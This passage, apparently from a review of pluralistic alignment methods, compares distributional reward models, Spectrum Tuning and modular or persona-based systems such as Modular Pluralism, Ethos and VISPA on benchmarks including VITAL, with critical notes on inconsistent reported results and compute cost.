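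| A > B > C (0.5), B > C > A (0.3), C > B > A (0.2) | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0 |

For example, the first error is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.2²)/3 = 0.18, and no single function has a smaller one. Adding a second function removes most of the error, and adding a third removes the rest. The developer can then train one language model per reward function and pick a model at random for each question, using the weights as probabilities. If each model gives the answer its reward function scores highest, the three models in the last row will answer A, B and C in the same proportions as the parents.

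But the comparisons do not determine that result. Another set, with weights of 0.3 on A > B > C, 0.2 on A > C > B and 0.5 on B > C > A, also gives 50%, 50% and 80%, so its error is zero too. No function in this set puts C first, so the system would answer A half the time, B half the time and never C. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons can't show how often people rank a response first among three or more. To learn that, the school would have to ask parents for their favourite or for a full ranking.

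Halpern and colleagues prove that an error of at most ε requires only on the order of 1/ε reward functions, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build a set one model at a time. The first reward model learns the share of raters who preferred each response, which many datasets omit because they record only the majority's choice. Each later model learns the remaining error, and the method then recalculates all the weights.

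On four datasets, two to four reward models together had a lower error on new prompts than is possible for any single reward function that always picks a winner. One of the four datasets used votes from scoring models instead of people. The researchers also checked that the reward models ranked the same responses differently, but they did not train a language model on each reward model. The experiments therefore show that a few reward functions can reproduce how people split over pairs of responses, but they did not test the distribution of the final answers.

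### Spectrum Tuning

Spectrum Tuning (Sorensen et al., 2025) trains a model on individual outputs, so nobody has to calculate percentages. Each training sequence has a description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. For the school, the description might be "Parents' views on a vaccination rule", and the outputs might be A, B, A, C, A and so on. The loss is computed only on the outputs, not on the description.

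The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by giving each possible output a probability equal to its expected share. For later outputs it can also use the earlier ones. If the first few parents all chose C, it should raise its estimate for C. The method leaves out the description in about a fifth of sequences so that the model also learns to work from examples alone. The data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, poems and random numbers.

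The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the pretrained versions of the same three models and tested them on seven datasets from other sources. The tuned models were closer to the target than the pretrained ones in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and further away in 1. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. Most of the advantage over instruction-tuned models therefore comes from starting with pretrained models, whose range of answers has not been narrowed by instruction tuning.

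The narrowing also seems to be reversible. When the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models instead, the average was again 0.069.

Spectrum Tuning also raised the share of probability on valid answers from about half in pretrained models to more than 90%. The divergence understates this benefit because the researchers rescaled the probabilities of valid answers before comparing them.

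The trained models generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests, and they often failed to follow instructions such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that chatting well and matching a population's distribution of answers may conflict so much that each needs its own model. A school could use an ordinary chatbot for advice and a specially trained model for forecasts.

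### Answers that nobody offered

Every method in this section learns from the answers that somebody chose to include. Suppose a developer has a chatbot write two replies about the school's rule and asks parents which they prefer. If the chatbot nearly always recommends a requirement, both replies will probably recommend one, one strictly and the other gently. Supporters of C will pick the gentle reply. The reward model will learn that some people like a softer tone, but the data won't show that a fifth of the parents want no requirement.

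More raters or a more representative sample would not solve this, because all the raters would still be comparing the same two replies. Pairwise calibration has the same problem. Its error is an average over responses that the starting model writes, so if that model never writes C, the error can be zero no matter how the reward functions score C. Surveys avoid the problem only for the options they list, so a model trained on the school's survey would still never suggest the free clinic.

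*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) makes this case against the usual way of collecting preferences. Its experiments show that the usual method cannot teach a model certain preferences. The paper introduces a dataset, Community Alignment, collected with a strategy designed to address the problem. It treats the ability to represent people's preferences as a necessary step towards systems such as *Modular Pluralism*, but it does not recommend that a model follow all of them. The school could do the equivalent by letting parents write their own answers first, then using those to decide which replies to compare.

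## Comparing the methods on the same benchmarks

Writing six responses and combining them takes several times as much computation as asking a model once, so it is worth doing only if it beats the simplest alternative, a single request with an added sentence asking for diverse views. Two groups of researchers compared these options on many of the same models and reached opposite conclusions.

### What the tests score

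The comparisons use five datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | Everyday situations, each with a list of relevant values, rights and duties | Summarising: the answer expresses many of the listed values. Selecting: the model judges correctly whether a named value supports an action, opposes it or could do either |
| OpinionQA | Survey questions for Americans | Selecting: the model's likeliest answer is the most common one in a named group |
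| MoralChoice | Dilemmas with two possible actions | Mixing: near-certainty on clear dilemmas and an even split on ambiguous ones |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey questions from many countries | Mixing: probabilities close to a country's real answers |
| VITAL | Health questions, filtered from existing datasets | All of these, for health |

An entailment model measures coverage by checking, for each listed value, whether any sentence of the answer expresses it. The mixing tests use the Jensen–Shannon distance, so lower scores are better. On the test with a named value, a model that guesses at random among the three verdicts is right a third of the time.

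Two of these targets do not measure what people think. Value Kaleidoscope contains the machine-written values that OP-GRPO trained on. In MoralChoice, the researchers set the target at 100/0 for clear dilemmas and 50/50 for ambiguous ones. A model that answered 50/50 to every dilemma would get a perfect score on the ambiguous half.

### The original results

*Modular Pluralism* compared its system with three alternatives. The first was the plain question. The second, prompting, added the sentence "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives". The third was routing, which sends the question to a single community model. The modular system won on nearly every test:

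| Test | Combining model | Plain question | Prompting | Routing | Modular system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | LLaMA3-8B | 21.3% | 31.1% | 25.9% | 38.8% |
| Coverage | Gemma-7B | 26.5% | 27.9% | 25.9% | 37.6% |
| Following a named value | ChatGPT | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Answering as an American group | ChatGPT | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Distance on moral dilemmas | LLaMA3-8B | 0.201 | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.170 |
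| Distance from national surveys | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

With ChatGPT, coverage was 29.0%, about 1.5 times that of the best alternative. The gains depended on the combining model. Compared with asking the plain question, coverage rose from 19.3% to 36.3% with the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 but fell from 16.8% to 15.0% with the 7-billion version. The smaller model may be too weak to summarize six comments well.

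Five people also compared 100 pairs of answers written with ChatGPT, and they preferred the modular system's answers to those of each alternative. Prompting came closest. The researchers report leads over prompting of 45.8% and 16.5%, but the text and a caption differ on which figure comes from people and which from GPT-4, so it is unclear whether people preferred the system by a wide margin or a modest one.

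### Health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested the same system on health. The team used a language model to pick out health questions on which people disagree, and collected 13,601 items based on situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. People checked a tenth of the data and judged 80% of that sample to be about health. One of the situations, "Abstain from vaccination", is close to the school's question, and its listed values include health, autonomy and a duty to protect others.

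This time prompting covered more values than the modular system with each of the eight aligned models. Prompting averaged 30.5% and the modular system 20.1%. With ChatGPT, prompting scored 32.2% and the modular system 18.1%. Even asking the plain question covered more values than the modular system with seven of the eight models. Human raters and GPT-4 also preferred prompting, though the human raters judged the modular system less harshly than GPT-4 did.

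The results for selection depended on the model. When the task was to follow a named value, prompting scored 14 to 26 points higher than the modular system with LLaMA3-8B, ChatGPT and the two Qwen2.5 models. The modular system scored higher with the other four models, but its scores with those four were at most 42%, not far above guessing.

The two methods were closer on the distributional tests, where the modular system did slightly better. Its average distance from national polls was 0.324, against 0.367 for prompting, and on moral dilemmas the distances were 0.220 and 0.255. But base models, which have had no alignment training, did better than either method when given only the question (0.264 and 0.172). This fits the earlier evidence that alignment training narrows a model's answers. A developer with access to a base model may not need a mixture.

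### Why the two studies disagree

Shetty and colleagues mainly blame the comments. The six community models were trained on political news and social media, which may contain little about organ donation or pain relief. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", the modular system's answer mentioned neither autonomy nor religious belief, and the researchers confirmed that none of the six comments mentioned either one.

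(The same example shows a limit of the test. The prompted answer covers more values, but neither answer points out that the donor would be left with no kidney.)

The political communities do not seem to be the whole problem, since replacing them with models trained on cultural texts raised coverage by only 0.1 to 2.5 points with the three combining models tested. Comments from six health-related roles, such as a community health worker, used in place of the community models covered 44.2% of the values, slightly less than the political models' 47.8%.

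The political comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, more than prompting achieved with any model, but the final answers covered only about 20%. This gap points to a second cause, which better communities would not fix. The combining model lost more than half of the values in the comments when it summarised them.

Length may explain much of the remaining difference. Each extra sentence is another chance to express a value, and the prompted answers averaged 13.2 sentences, compared with 8.5 for the modular system. Per sentence, the two covered almost the same amount, at 2.3 and 2.4 percentage points. Across all 32 combinations of an aligned model and a method, the correlation between length and coverage is 0.81. Length may not be the cause, because an answer with more views will naturally be longer. But a combining model that puts two views in one sentence can lose credit for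 a good summary. A fairer test would give every method the same number of sentences.

The health topic may also get too much of the blame, because the modular system scored lower when other researchers ran it on the original data. Its coverage with LLaMA2-13B has at least three published values:

| Who ran it | Situations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The original researchers | General | 29.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | General | 22.2% |
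| Shetty and colleagues | Health | 14.8% |

Half of the drop from 29.4% to 14.8% therefore appears without any change of topic. One possible reason is that Zhong and colleagues list version 0.3 of Mistral-7B among their models, while the original community models were built on version 0.2. (The original paper also prints 15.0% for LLaMA2-13B in one table, but all five LLaMA2-13B scores in that row match the results for the 7-billion model, so this is probably a copying error.)

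The other scores from this rerun are even further from the originals. Accuracy at selection was 34.5%, compared with 52.2% for following a named value in the original. The distance for mixing was 0.56, compared with 0.24 on moral dilemmas and 0.29 on national surveys in the original. The samples differ because Zhong and colleagues used only the first 1,000 cases for each aim, which may not be typical.

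Zheng and colleagues report the same three scores in their VISPA paper. They describe the scores as coming from new runs, but every digit matches, as do the three scores for Ethos. The matching scores should not count as independent confirmation that the original results were too high.

The selection results also suggest that the researchers ran the system differently in the two studies. VITAL's items with named values come from Value Kaleidoscope, and ChatGPT's accuracy with prompting was similar in both studies, at 65.9% and 69.8%, but the modular system's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 47.0%. A change of topic seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, especially as the question itself names the value.

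The health study is still good evidence that a one-sentence prompt can match or beat a complicated system, but weaker evidence that health is a special case.

### Ethos and VISPA

Zhong and colleagues designed Ethos, which invents personas for each question, partly in response to the health results. VISPA, which steers a model toward six relevant values, followed. The VISPA paper's main table has no column for prompting, so the table below adds the scores from the health study:

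| Combining model | Plain question | Prompting | Modular system | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
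| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA scores higher than prompting with all seven models, but its lead is only 2 to 3 points with five of them. Ethos has the highest scores with the two Qwen2.5 models but scores lower than prompting with four of the other five. Qwen2.5-7B generated the comments for Ethos, and these may be easier for models in the same family to summarise. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is also uncertain because another table in the Ethos paper gives 25.5% instead of 42.7%.

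The comparison between VISPA and prompting is reasonable but not certain. The two studies used the same 1,649 situations and the same versions of the models, and Zheng and colleagues copied their other baselines from the earlier papers. However, they name the same entailment model as the health study in their text but a different one in their list of models. If they used the second, it would affect only VISPA's scores. In the original experiments, switching entailment models nearly doubled the modular system's coverage with ChatGPT, so a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily come from a different entailment model.

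Two volunteers also preferred VISPA's answers. They compared 100 pairs of answers for each rival and chose VISPA's in 84 pairs against the plain question, 65 against the modular system and 55 against Ethos, with 30 ties against Ethos. They did not compare VISPA with prompting. The modular system did better against VISPA than the plain question did, although its coverage is lower than the plain question's with six of the seven models. This is another sign that the entailment test undervalues the modular system's short summaries.

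**Selection.** VISPA follows a named value with an average accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 53.3% for prompting, 45.7% for Ethos and 44.1% for the modular system. Much of VISPA's lead over Ethos and the modular system comes from the wording of the request. Zheng and colleagues asked for a free-form comment on how the value applies, rather than a choice between three letters. In a test with ten fixed values, this change alone raised VISPA's average from 45.6% to 52.9%. With the three-letter choice, VISPA would have been level with Ethos.

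On questions about American groups, none of the systems beat the plain question on average. The plain question scored 53.8% and VISPA 50.1%. The main text of the Ethos paper reports much higher accuracy for Ethos, such as 64.8% with ChatGPT. But the detailed results in its appendix are 49.9% for groups and 48.0% for named values, and no average of those two could reach 64.8%.

Mixing gives the most consistent improvement over asking the plain question. With all seven models, Ethos came closer to national polls than the modular system did, while the modular system did better on moral dilemmas. VISPA has the best average on both.

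Some of this improvement probably comes from averaging six overconfident distributions, which spreads out the probabilities regardless of whose views the responses express. When Zheng and colleagues gave VISPA six random values, its average distance across six combining models was 0.272, the same as the modular system's and lower than the 0.338 for the plain question. Relevant values did better still, as described earlier, so the content of the responses also matters.

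Prompting was also at a disadvantage in the mixing tests. The added sentence asked the model to make its "confidence scores" match the real distribution, and the researchers read the probabilities it gave to each answer letter. Meister and colleagues found that models are much better at stating percentages in words than at expressing them through such probabilities. These benchmarks do not test stated percentages, which might beat all the mixtures with a single request.

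### Newer models

Most of these models are old. "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, and the open models came out between 2023 and 2024. Zheng and colleagues added two models from 2025, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Gemma-3: plain question | Gemma-3: VISPA | Qwen3: plain question | Qwen3: VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 32.4% | 37.8% | 23.0% | 38.2% |
| Following a named value | 72.5% | 63.1% | 57.1% | 59.2% |
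| Answering as an American group | 60.6% | 53.2% | 67.4% | 57.4% |
| Distance from national polls | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.349 | 0.257 |
| Distance on moral dilemmas | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.167 |

VISPA still improves coverage and mixing, but it makes selection worse in three of the four comparisons. These models can already follow a named value or answer as a given group would fairly well, and a comment from a weaker model may distract them. The modular system is even worse at selection, with accuracies between 40% and 48%. It remains useful for mixing, and with Gemma-3 it comes closer than VISPA to both the polls (0.275) and the moral targets (0.218).

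None of these four papers tests the methods with a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from the OP-GRPO study, where GPT-5.4 working alone equalled a modular system built around Qwen3-14B on one test and beat it on another. That comparison doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would perform as the combining model. A stronger model might leave out fewer of the comments' views when it summarises them, as the results for the LLaMA2 family suggest. It might also be able to produce most of those views without the comments, in which case they would add little.

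### Cost

*Modular Pluralism* puts the extra computation at about 10%. This figure is the total size of six 7-billion-parameter community models divided by the size of a 405-billion-parameter combining model, which stands in for GPT-4 (6 × 7 / 405 = 10.4%). Most of the experiments used combining models with 14 billion or 7 billion parameters, for which the same formula gives 300% and 600%.

The formula also leaves out the combining model's own computation. That model reads up to 3,072 tokens of comments when summarising and answers the question six times when mixing. The paper gives a lower figure of 1.7% for selection because it assumes that only one community model needs to run. That is true of routing, but selection as the paper defines it needs all six comments before it can choose one.

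Ethos and VISPA don't require fine-tuned community models, but they require more computation for each question. Ethos uses a large reasoning model to invent personas, although a designer could prepare a set in advance. VISPA takes around 50 seconds per question to produce its comments, several times as long as the community models take.

VISPA's coverage is 5 points higher than prompting's on average, but VISPA uses more computation. A fairer comparison than a single prompted answer would use the same amount of computation for prompting, for example by generating six prompted answers and merging them. These papers do not test that.

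The table below shows VITAL scores averaged over the seven combining models that the health, Ethos and VISPA papers share. All rows except the first use aligned models. The compute figures are for one question, and a "run" is one use of the combining model.

| Method | Coverage (summarise) | Named value (select) | American group (select) | Polls (mix) | Dilemmas (mix) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
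| Base model, plain question | 17.4% | 50.9% | 44.9% | 0.263 | 0.172 | 1 run |
| Plain question | 26.9% | 53.5% | 53.8% | 0.368 | 0.302 | 1 run |
| Prompting | 31.4% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 0.364 | 0.259 | 1 run |
| Routing | 23.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% | 0.456 | 0.331 | 1 comment and 2 runs |
| Modular system | 20.3% | 44.1% | 46.1% | 0.318 | 0.218 | 6 comments, then 1 run to summarise, 2 to select or 6 to mix |
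| Ethos | 29.9% | 45.7% | 49.0% | 0.263 | 0.247 | As the modular system, plus inventing 6 personas |
| VISPA | 36.4% | 55.0% | 50.1% | 0.254 | 0.202 | As the modular system, plus scoring 31 values and steering each comment |
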